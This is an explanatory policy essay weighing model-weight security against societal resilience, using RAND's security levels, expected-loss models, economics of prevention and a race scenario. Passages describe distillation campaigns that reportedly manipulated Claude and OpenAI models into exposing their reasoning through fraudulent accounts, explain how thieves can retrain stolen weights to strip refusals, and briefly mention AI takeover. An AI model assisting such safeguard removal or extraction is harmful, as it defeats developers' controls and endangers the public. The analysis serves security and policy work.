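# Model-weight security and societal resilience: whether they replace or reinforce each other

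## What weight security and societal resilience are

Model-weight security and societal resilience are two ways to limit the harm people can do with advanced AI. Weight security is the set of measures that keep outsiders and insiders from copying a developer's trained model. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to resist harm from AI, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to it, whoever holds the model. AI companies handle most weight security, while resilience depends on many others, including hospitals, software makers, DNA suppliers and governments. Since all of them have limited money and time, it matters whether better resilience makes weight security less necessary or more valuable.

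### Model weights and what a thief gains

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the architecture, which is the arrangement of computations that uses them, they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Producing the weights is the expensive part. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer can remember it and a thief might infer it from the weights.

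A developer that keeps its weights private can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, close suspicious accounts, and fix a flaw for every user at once. Someone with a copy of the weights can avoid these controls. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that they can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the code that filters its answers. The developer cannot see this use or recall the copy. A thief also doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

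Much of this also applies to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama and DeepSeek with R1. But a developer that plans to publish can first filter dangerous material out of the training data and test how the model behaves once users strip its safeguards, while one that expected to keep its weights private may have done neither before a theft. Publication also gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers, whereas a thief can keep a copy secret.

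Distillation is a third route to a rival's capabilities. A company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, so it doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights. Developers do this routinely with their own models. In October 2026 Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese laboratories of doing it covertly with its Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators allegedly used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts and added a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, which then became training data. OpenAI has described a similar campaign, part of which it linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying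 AI Model Reasoning*, OpenAI said the operators manipulated the model into showing its reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

Distillation may be happening on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But distillation produces a different model with only some of the original's abilities, and the original developer has chances to interfere during the process. Anthropic shut down the campaigns it found, and it reports that one of the accused companies, Zhipu, gave up on distilling Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, after finding the defences too hard to get past. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once. RAND lists distillation among the attacks on a model's weights because its study covered mimicry as well as copying,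 but the two call for different defences.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Several developers now refer to these levels in their own policies.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
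| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weight storage on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
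| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The definitions are deliberately loose. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop its attackers, while RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly make that claim. A single level also hides differences in how well a system resists each kind of attack. RAND counted 38 kinds, including unpatched software, forgotten spare copies, bribery and armed break-in. Strength against one does not make up for weakness against another, so a company with excellent software security is not secure if one of its engineers can be bribed.

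RAND built the levels from interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker. Others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In mid-2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies and that some of the work would take years.

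### The state of weight security in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to be true in late November 2026. The Reuters reporter Alper wrote around the end of September, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases are known, but named none. The article covered a request by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, that five American companies hand over data on every known attempt to access their weights. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently, citing Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Llama leaked without a break-in, a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

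Intruders broke into the systems of the best-known AI developers in 2026, apparently without reaching model weights. Researchers from the firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that three people did it in under 72 hours and spent less than $3,000 on AI services. The same article covers an October breach of Anthropic, in which a start-up called Cathedral exploited flaws in software that Anthropic buys from outside suppliers and read salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic says the intruders reached neither its code nor its weights. That is the company's own account, and Cathedral, which sells cybersecurity, has reasons to make the breach sound serious. Alex Stamos, a security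 executive at another AI company who reviewed the findings, thought Cathedral had found something big. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #192*, says that friendly testers carried out most of the important recent hacks and that this luck will eventually run out.

The lack of a confirmed theft should give little reassurance about states. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the great majority of the state operations they knew about never became public.

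There is little evidence of which security level each company has reached. No outside auditor seems to have published a rating on RAND's scale, so the available assessments mostly judge what companies say they plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the shared components of twelve developers' policies. The blog ailabwatch assessed some of these plans before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. It interpreted OpenAI's security plans as "SL2 or slightly better" and noted that Google DeepMind recommends protection from SL2 up to SL4 as its models grow more capable, with few details. Anthropic was then the only company that said it wanted to stop states from stealing its weights. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, ailabwatch equated that aim with SL5 and doubted that Anthropic was on course to meet it in time.

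Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) criticised a framework that refers to SL2, SL3 and SL4 without specifying the measures for each. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. They also wrote that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The newest broad review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the highest grade, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, and failed DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades also cover risk assessment and governance, so they are a weak guide to weight security.

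In the public record, some companies state SL3 as a goal, but none has demonstrated SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, argues that even models used only internally need protection against the attackers RAND assigns to SL4.

### Societal resilience

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms caused by general-purpose AI. In their examples for cyberattacks, multifactor authentication helps an organisation resist a break-in. Dividing a network into sealed segments lets it absorb one, because the rest of the network keeps running. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and reporting incidents to a competent body helps everyone adapt before the next attack. For an engineered disease, the corresponding examples are screening of DNA orders, early detection and quarantine,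 stockpiled vaccines, and stronger international rules on biosecurity. All of these measures come from experience with threats that did not involve AI, and Bengio and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-enabled harm.

A more precise account of where such measures act comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They break the path from an AI system to its consequences into five steps:

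- Development: someone builds a system with a given capability.
- Diffusion: the capability becomes available to various users.
- Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm.
- Initial harm: the use succeeds in its immediate aim.
- Impact: further damage follows, such as deaths or economic loss.

Safety training affects how AI models are developed, while weight security limits how they spread. Bernardi and colleagues use the word "adaptation" only for measures that take development and diffusion as given and reduce the resulting damage. They divide these measures into three types: avoidance makes harmful use harder or costlier, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits its impact once it has succeeded. They define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt in these ways.

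Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, fraudulent emails tailored to particular people, and sends them to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Suppose the model was stolen. The company can practise avoidance by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can help by making the threat of punishment credible. If the emails go out anyway, the company's defences can include staff training, software that warns of suspicious messages, and a rule that only a few employees can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the files and sells them to a foreign government, some remedies remain. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The authorities can also make it less attractive for engineers with the relevant know-how to work for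 the buyer, who often needs that know-how to use the documents.

Most of these steps work equally well whether the criminal stole the model, downloaded it or paid for a subscription, because they don't need the AI developer's cooperation. Such measures are theft-robust, meaning they still work after the weights are stolen. We can sort the common measures fairly well by who has to act for them to work, though some fall in between.

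| Measure | Step it acts on | After theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Development | Fails, because the thief can retrain the model |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Development | Partly survives, because the thief has to supply the missing knowledge |
| Filters, usage monitoring, account bans | Diffusion | Fail, because the thief runs the model elsewhere |
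| Criminal penalties for misuse | Use | Survive only where the police can identify and reach the offender |
| Screening of DNA orders | Use | Survives |
| Patched software, phishing warnings | Initial harm | Survive |
| Offline backups, vaccine stockpiles | Impact | Survive |

A resilience measure that still works after a model's weights are stolen may not be strong enough. For example, phishing-warning software keeps running after a theft, but it may catch fewer messages if the stolen model writes better ones than the software has processed before.

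### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes when having more of one lowers the benefit of adding to the other. A raincoat and an umbrella are substitutes because someone in a good raincoat gains less from an umbrella than someone in a cotton shirt. Two goods are complements when having more of one raises the benefit of adding to the other. A smoke alarm and a fire escape are complements because an early warning is more useful to people who have a way out.

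The same test applies to the two protections. Write H(s, r) for the expected harm from AI when weight security stands at level s and resilience at level r. The benefit of one more step of security is then

H(s, r) − H(s + 1, r).

If this difference shrinks as r rises, security and resilience are substitutes. If it grows, they are complements. For example, suppose a step of security prevents 10 units of expected harm in a poorly prepared society. If the same step would prevent 6 units in a better prepared society, the two are substitutes, and if it would prevent 14, they are complements. The relation is symmetric, so if more resilience raises or lowers the value of a step of security, more security does the same to the value of a step of resilience. Both can be worth having even if they are substitutes.

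As resilience grows, additional weight security could become less or more valuable. It could become less valuable because a thief can do less damage with a stolen model once software makers have patched their products and suppliers screen DNA orders, so preventing the theft saves less. It could become more valuable because defences take time to build. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability. Weight security can help protect that buffer, which is worth more to a society that is able to use it to build defences.

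## How resilience lowers the level of security required

A stolen model does less damage in a well-prepared society, so such a society can accept a higher chance of theft. The simplest model of this effect multiplies two numbers. Let p be the probability that someone steals a model's weights in a given year, and D the damage that follows if they do. Then

expected loss = p × D.

D includes only the harm that the theft adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, D is close to zero.

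Now suppose the society is willing to accept an expected loss of L each year. The highest theft probability it can tolerate is

maximum p = L / D.

If a society tolerates an expected loss of 1 and a theft would cause damage of 100, the highest tolerable probability of theft is 1%. If faster software patching, wider screening of DNA orders and more backups reduce the damage to 20, that maximum rises to 5%. These figures are assumed and in arbitrary units, but cutting the damage to a fifth generally makes five times the theft probability tolerable. Once the damage is no greater than the tolerated loss, the society could tolerate a theft that was certain to happen.

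Under the same formula, the two protections are substitutes. The table shows the expected loss for two theft probabilities and two amounts of damage, again using assumed figures.

| | Damage of 100 | Damage of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft probability of 50% | 50 | 10 |
| Theft probability of 10% | 10 | 2 |

Cutting the probability of theft from 50% to 10% reduces expected damage by 40 units if a theft would do 100 units of damage, but by only 8 if it would do 20. Likewise, cutting the damage from 100 units to 20 reduces expected damage by 40 units when the probability of theft is 50%, but by only 8 when it is 10%. Either measure alone reduces expected damage by 40 units, and both together reduce it by only 48.

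Security levels are discrete, so a society may have to improve its resilience a great deal before a developer can drop to a lower one. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 30% at SL2, 4% at SL3 and 0.8% at SL4, and the expected yearly loss must stay below 1. If a theft would do 100 units of damage, only SL4 meets this limit. If resilience cuts the damage by 70%, to 30 units, the developer still needs SL4, because the chance of theft must stay below 3.3%. At 20 units, SL3 is enough.

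The effect of resilience also depends on who steals the model. Suppose that moving from SL2 to SL3 cuts the chance of theft by criminals from 20% to 2%, and that moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the chance of theft by states from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that either theft would cause 50 units of damage, and that resilience reduces this to 10 for criminals but only to 40 for states, because states have more skilled people and may want the model for purposes that resilience doesn't affect. On these assumed figures, the expected damage prevented by moving to SL3 falls from 9 units to 1.8, while the figure for moving to SL4 falls only from 4 to 3.2. The developer can't skip SL3 to save money, since SL4 builds on it. Much better resilience against crime may therefore leave the required security level unchanged.

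Resilience also has an advantage that the formula does not show, because it reduces the damage from a theft at any developer. If five developers hold similar models and each has an independent 1% chance of theft, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights is about 4.9%. Keeping the total at 1% would require each developer to reduce its own chance to about 0.2%. If society reduces the damage from a theft from 100 to 20, it can accept the 4.9% chance, and none of the five developers has to make that reduction.

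### Prevention and damage reduction in economics

Economists have studied similar pairs of protections since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection from self-insurance. Courbage, Peter and colleagues, in *Prevention and Precaution*, define self-protection as an investment that makes a loss less likely and self-insurance as one that makes it less severe. Weight security is self-protection because it makes theft less likely, and resilience is a form of self-insurance because it reduces the harm a theft causes. A measure such as DNA screening is still self-insurance when it stops an attack completely, because the weights have already been stolen.

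Ehrlich and Becker also explain, in a passage that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, that insurance bought from a company discourages the buyer from preventing losses because it narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes. But they found that insurance can also encourage prevention if the insurer charges less to customers who lower their risk. In that case, insurance and prevention can be complements.

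When people are averse to risk, resilience reduces the value of security by more than p × D implies. Suppose a country has wealth of 100 and its wellbeing is the square root of its wealth, so each additional unit of wealth matters less than the one before. A loss of 96 would leave it with 4 and cut its wellbeing from 10 to 2. If resilience reduced the loss to 19, the country would keep 81 and its wellbeing would fall only to 9. The loss would be about one-fifth as large, but preventing it would be worth only one-eighth as much.

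Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied these ideas to whole countries, which usually can't buy insurance against wars or epidemics. Their example is an island that floods. Dikes make floods rarer, and a stockpile of food makes each flood less harmful. Without dikes, the island floods every other year, so the islanders must build their whole stockpile in the one dry year before each flood. With 6-foot dikes, floods come every sixth year, and the islanders can build the same stockpile by setting aside a fifth of it in each of the five dry years. With 15-foot dikes, they need to set aside only a tenth in each of ten dry years. In this example, prevention reduces the amount of food the islanders must set aside each year to limit the damage, which is a reason to want both.

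A government can easily overlook this saving. Suppose each flood costs 60 units (an assumed figure) and the islanders stockpile enough to be as well off in flood years as in dry ones. Stockpiling costs them 30 units in every dry year without dikes, and 10 with 6-foot dikes. The dikes would therefore save the island 20 units a year, but an official in charge of dikes who compared flood years with dry years would see no difference, and might conclude that dikes are worthless.

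Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard. Moral hazard normally means that insured people take less care because someone else will pay, but here the country itself pays. They show that if a country can self-insure at a fair price and doesn't coordinate the two kinds of spending, it will spend nothing on prevention. They argue that the problem persists when additional stockpiling brings diminishing returns. The published version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, keeps the finding of misallocation. They conclude that governments focus too much on coping with disasters and too little on making them less likely.

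This theoretical result concerns a single loss of known size and frequency, so it applies only partly to AI. Stronger weight security reduces the cost of resilience when that cost rises with the number of thefts, as with restoring damaged systems or compensating victims. It doesn't reduce the cost of a software patch, which is the same whether or not anyone has stolen a model. The warning about separate budgets seems more relevant, because different organisations pay for the two protections. A government that judged weight security only by the damage remaining after its own spending on resilience could undervalue it, just as the official undervalued the dikes.

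Ihori and McGuire also considered allies who share the benefits of each other's spending, and found that they tend to specialise. Sometimes one country pays for prevention and the other for damage reduction, and both do better than they would alone. In other cases one country pays for everything and gains nothing from the alliance, while the other benefits without paying. Only a few countries are home to frontier AI developers, so the rest could end up investing in resilience and relying on those few for weight security.

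### The comparison with climate policy

Climate policy involves a similar choice between mitigation, which means reducing net greenhouse gas emissions to limit climate change, and adaptation, which means preparing for the change that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues compare their idea of adaptation to AI with climate adaptation, and cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. In *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, Kane and Shogren (2000) used the economics of risk to look for the best mix of the two. They thought that understanding how mitigation and adaptation affect each other could reduce risk more for less money, and that policymakers often neglected this interaction.

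Researchers have since disagreed about whether mitigation and adaptation are complements, partly because they use the word differently. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, distinguish a loose meaning from a technical one. In the loose sense, which simple economic analysis supports, mitigation and adaptation are complements because it is usually best to use both, and to do more of both when the expected damage rises. In the technical sense, they are complements only if a fall in the cost of mitigation makes it best to do more of both. Across a range of models, Ingham and colleagues found that the two are generally substitutes in the technical sense. They can be complements in the special case where the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation, which is similar to Ihori and McGuire's example of dikes making stockpiling cheaper.

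The looser meaning explains some of the apparent disagreement. In *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013) modelled the best timing of climate spending and found that early investment in mitigation should come first, followed by large spending on adaptation a few decades later. They called the two complements because the ability to adapt made mitigation cheaper but did not justify delaying it. Their result is compatible with substitution in the technical sense, since a government can need both policies and still need less of one when it has more of the other. Bernardi and colleagues also use the word loosely when they urge adaptation to AI as a "complement" to controls on AI capabilities. They argue that such controls will sometimes fail and will become harder to apply as more developers become able to build advanced AI. That supports having both, but it doesn't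 show that better weight security makes resilience more valuable.

Climate policy offers no general answer to whether mitigation and adaptation replace or reinforce each other. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, wrote in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) that they "may be complementary, substitutable, independent or competitive". The most useful case for AI involves a threshold. In *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools for reducing the risk of climate impacts*, Yohe and Strzepek (2007) studied flooding along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. They found that mitigation made adaptation better at keeping conditions within tolerable limits where the climate changed smoothly and manageably, but could make adaptation less productive during some periods where the effects varied over time.

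### When neither protection is enough alone

Under the formula p × D, every reduction in damage or in the probability of theft helps at least a little. This does not hold when defenders have limited capacity. A hospital system may cope with a small outbreak but break down in a large one, and a country's incident-response teams can handle only so many serious cyberattacks at once.

Suppose that a catastrophe occurs whenever there are more capable attackers than defences can handle. Initially there are 10 attackers, and defences can handle 3. If better weight security reduces the number of attackers to 6, the catastrophe still occurs. It also occurs if greater resilience only raises the number that defences can handle to 7. But if both changes happen, defences can handle all 6 attackers, and the catastrophe is prevented. The security improvement helps only if resilience also improves, so the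 two are complements in this example.

Security and resilience would be substitutes if the society had started closer to safety. With 8 attackers and a capacity of 7, either removing one attacker or adding one unit of capacity would be enough, and doing one would make the other unnecessary.

Nobody knows the number of attackers or the exact breaking point, so the chance of catastrophe probably changes gradually. The assumed figures below show how this affects the result.

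| Attackers minus capacity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 8 | 94% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −4 | 20% |
| −8 | 6% |

A security improvement that removes four attackers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 14 percentage points in a society that starts at 8. If resilience has already added capacity for four more attackers, the same improvement lowers the chance by 30 points, so resilience has made security more valuable. In a society that starts at 0, the improvement lowers the chance by 30 points without the added resilience but only 14 points with it, so resilience has made security less valuable. Badly exposed societies therefore have the strongest reason to improve both, while societies that are already fairly safe can trade one for the other.

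Weight security can greatly affect the number of attackers, because one theft may create many of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a developer publishes a model, a professional team can remove its safeguards and share the altered version for anyone to run, so ordinary users don't need to do this themselves. A thief could share a stolen model in the same way. The largest models still require substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits how many people could use them effectively.

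### Using resilience to decide on open release

Open release is the extreme case of relying on societal resilience instead of model-weight security, because everyone gets the weights. If a society could safely allow a developer to publish a model, it could probably also tolerate the theft of that model, although theft and publication aren't exactly alike.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation can make open release possible. Without adaptation, they write, the main ways to avoid unacceptable harm from open models involve restricting openness, which also gives up benefits such as outside scrutiny and wider innovation. Adaptation can reduce the harm while keeping more of those benefits, but they don't say how much adaptation would be enough for a model of a given capability.

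Tse and colleagues went further in November 2026 by including resilience in the threshold for release. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. They consider four things:

- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people will use the model.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm with it.
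- Enabling capability: the most dangerous things that a well-resourced actor could get the model to do, including through further training.
- Societal resilience: how well the society can cope with that harm.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that capacity, so a model that is acceptable in a resilient society could be unacceptable in a fragile one. This is close to the reasoning behind L / D, although Tse and colleagues don't use a formula.

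They sort models into three zones. Developers can fully release green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. As an example of caution, they cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, released in 2026. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that allow open release, and although the example shows a developer being careful about a model, it doesn't show the developer measuring how resilient a society was.

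Applying the threshold to a public release raises two further problems. First, Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people in every country can download published weights. If one country has cut its potential damage to 20 and another still faces damage of 100, a release that is acceptable for the first may be reckless for the second. Second, publication is permanent, so the developer can't take a model back if it later moves into the red zone because someone finds a new way to misuse it or because defences weaken. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, even when each release looks acceptable. A developer that relies on resilience to justify publication therefore has to be confident about future resilience as well as current resilience. A company that keeps its weights private can tighten its security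 later, as long as no one has already stolen them.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give resilience a smaller role. They want developers to release a model openly only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and governments to invest in preparedness as well. They found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

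### The difficulty of measuring resilience

Setting a security level with any of these models requires an estimate of how much damage a theft would do in a particular society. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across their four dimensions, and under resilience they list factors such as public education about misinformation, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory checks on DNA orders. They don't explain how to estimate the damage or give a scale for combining these factors, so two careful assessors could reach very different answers about the same country.

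Such a judgment is hard to support given the lack of evidence that Bengio and colleagues found, although they consider some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, relatively mature. One of the few international comparisons they present is a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It recorded how prepared people thought they were, which may differ from how well their defences would perform.

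To get better evidence, Bernardi and colleagues suggest evaluating measures through modelling, controlled trials and natural experiments, then monitoring the results after introducing them. They also propose that organisations test society for weaknesses, as security teams do when they attack their own systems. But they expect AI's role in causing harm to be much more indirect and unpredictable than smoking's, so it will be harder to tell which measures helped. Rare catastrophes are especially difficult to learn from, because a country that has avoided one may have been lucky rather than well defended.

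Uncertainty about resilience affects the theft probability a society should accept. Suppose the damage from a theft is equally likely to be 20 or 180. The average is 100, so a society that tolerates an expected loss of 1 can accept a theft probability of at most 1%. Planners who optimistically assumed damage of 20 would allow 5%, and the expected loss would be five times what the society had agreed to accept. These figures are illustrative, but the same error can arise whenever planners base the security level on the resilience they hope to have.

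Good measurements in one area aren't enough either. Some parts of resilience are fairly easy to track, such as the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders or the time organisations take to install patches. But a thief gets all of the model's capabilities, so the required security depends on the total damage. Suppose cyberattacks account for 60 of the 100 units of damage and biological attacks for the other 40. If strong evidence showed that new defences had cut the cyber damage by 90%, the total would fall to 46 and the maximum acceptable theft probability would rise from 1% to about 2.2%. To raise it much further, the society would need similar evidence for biological defences.

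Courbage and colleagues distinguish prevention from precaution, which they define as acting to reduce a possible harm when information is limited but may improve later. For the most capable models, choosing a security level currently looks more like precaution. Developers can relax security if good evidence of resilience arrives, but nobody can recover stolen weights if the evidence turns out to be bad. That favours assuming a theft would do great damage until someone shows otherwise. Resilience can more safely guide decisions about weaker models, especially when similar ones are already freely available and a theft or publication would add little harm.

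## Harms from theft that resilience does not reduce

Resilience reduces only part of the damage from a theft, although the calculations so far treated all of it as a single number, D, that shrinks as resilience improves. Patches and backups help if a criminal uses a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, but they do little if a rival government uses it to speed up its own AI research. That government's gain shifts the balance of power between the two countries, and a well-prepared society can lose as much from the shift as a fragile one.

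### Fixed capabilities and relative position

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes fixed-capability targets from frontier targets. Policies with a fixed-capability target are meant to control a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Those with a frontier target cover the most advanced systems at any given time. The distinction matters because the cost of reaching a given level falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. By contrast, the cost of training the most advanced model keeps rising, so few organisations can do it and governments can keep track of them more easily.

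Toner concludes that trying to stop a fixed capability from spreading indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive, and that societies should use the adaptation buffer to build defences. But she says this argument does not apply to frontier targets. Nor does it cover AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control. People have a lot of experience adapting to the misuse of tools, but none adapting to machines more capable than they are. She also says her view is not very different from that of people who want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American frontier models. Her case for resilience is therefore a poor argument for relaxing weight security in general.

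We can divide the damage from a theft in a similar way:

D = F(r) + R.

Theft of model weights can cause damage that depends on the thief's absolute capabilities, which resilience reduces, and damage from a rival's improved relative position, which resilience does not affect. Suppose, for illustration, that the first kind starts at 70 units and the second is 30, and that society tolerates an expected loss of 1 unit a year. It can then accept a 1% annual probability of theft. Resilience that halves the first kind of damage raises the acceptable probability to about 1.5%. Even perfect resilience would raise it only to 3.3%, because the 30 units of damage from the rival's relative gain would remain. For that damage, resilience and weight security are neither substitutes nor complements, because preventing the theft avoids the same loss however resilient the society is.

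R is also harder to define than F because a loss of relative position benefits the thief, whereas a pathogen harms people everywhere. The loss harms everyone only if the narrower gap leads both sides to build powerful AI less carefully, and most of the arguments below concern that possibility.

### What a rival state gains from the weights

States have stolen this kind of advantage before, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the F-35 fighter aircraft as an example. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone. China stole many of the designs and used them to build a similar aircraft. American hospitals and power stations could not have reduced that loss by preparing better.

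Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists the reasons someone might steal a frontier model. Some thefts lead to harms that resilience can reduce, such as when the thief removes the model's safeguards so that it will help with bioterrorism. Selling access to the public is unlikely to pay, because a country like Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. Selling the weights to another state may not pay much either if open-weight models are only a few months behind.

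Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released. If OpenAI had an internal model that made its AI research five times faster, a thief could run it and speed up its own research by a similar factor. The weights alone would reveal the architecture but few of the training methods, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents. The thief would mainly gain a model that could do research nonstop, although someone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too.

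Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated the loss of America's lead as the central danger of theft in *Situational Awareness*. He thought stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but stealing an automated AI researcher could let China automate its own research immediately and eliminate any American lead. In his account, both countries would then rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and neither would have time to make it safe. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

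### How a theft could cut the leader's margin from 17 months to 5

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, put numbers on this concern in an online exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In Levin's example, X is the leading company or country and Y is its rival. He makes these assumptions:

- X has an AI system that can automate 90% of AI research tasks.
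- At full speed, X needs 4 months to train a much better system, then another 4 months to reach superintelligence. X is 80% confident that each step will take between 2 and 8 months. Y knows less about X and estimates between 1 and 16.
- Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. Y's own range for each step is 10 to 40 months, and X's range for Y is 5 to 80.
- Without X's weights, Y would need about 18 months to build a similar system, with an 80% range of 12 to 24.
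- Neither side can verify a promise by the other to spend half its computing power on safety.

If X wants to be fairly sure of finishing first, it has to plan around the shortest times in these ranges.

| | After a theft | Without a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time for Y to get a system like X's | 0 months | 12 months |
| Shortest time for Y's next step | 5 months | 5 months |
| Margin X can count on | 5 months | 17 months |
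| Time X needs at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Time to spare | None (3 months short) | 9 months |

With a margin of 17 months, X can slow down. If research speed is proportional to computing power, X could devote 53% of its computing power to safety and still finish in time. It would also have another year to negotiate with Y and develop ways to verify an agreement. With only 5 months, X could not be confident of winning even if it devoted no computing power to safety.

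However, the 5 months cover only one of the two steps that Y needs to reach superintelligence. Adding the shortest times for both steps gives a margin of 10 months after a theft and 22 without one. Protecting the weights still adds 12 months, the shortest time in which Y could build a similar system itself. But by this count, X could finish with two months to spare even after a theft, and could spend 20% of its computing power on safety.

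The central estimates are even more favourable to X. After a theft, Y would need 40 months for both steps and X would need 8. The pressure to race therefore comes from unlikely outcomes and how much each side fears them. Levin assumes that governments would consider a rival's victory better than extinction, but perhaps only slightly, and he expects companies to fear a rival's victory less. The uncertainties may also be linked, because if the next step is easy for Y, it will probably be easy for X too, and X has five times the computing power. Y's best chance is that X has misjudged something particular to Y, such as hidden data centres or a better training method.

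The assumed lag of 18 months may be too long. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leading models. If Y could build its own version of X's system in as little as 3 months, protecting the weights would raise X's margin only from 5 months to 8 by Levin's count. X would have just enough time to finish at full speed, with none left for safety. DeepSeek was assessing its own model, though, and a gap in general performance may differ from the gap in automated research. A rival that trails the best public model is also further behind any better model the leader uses only internally.

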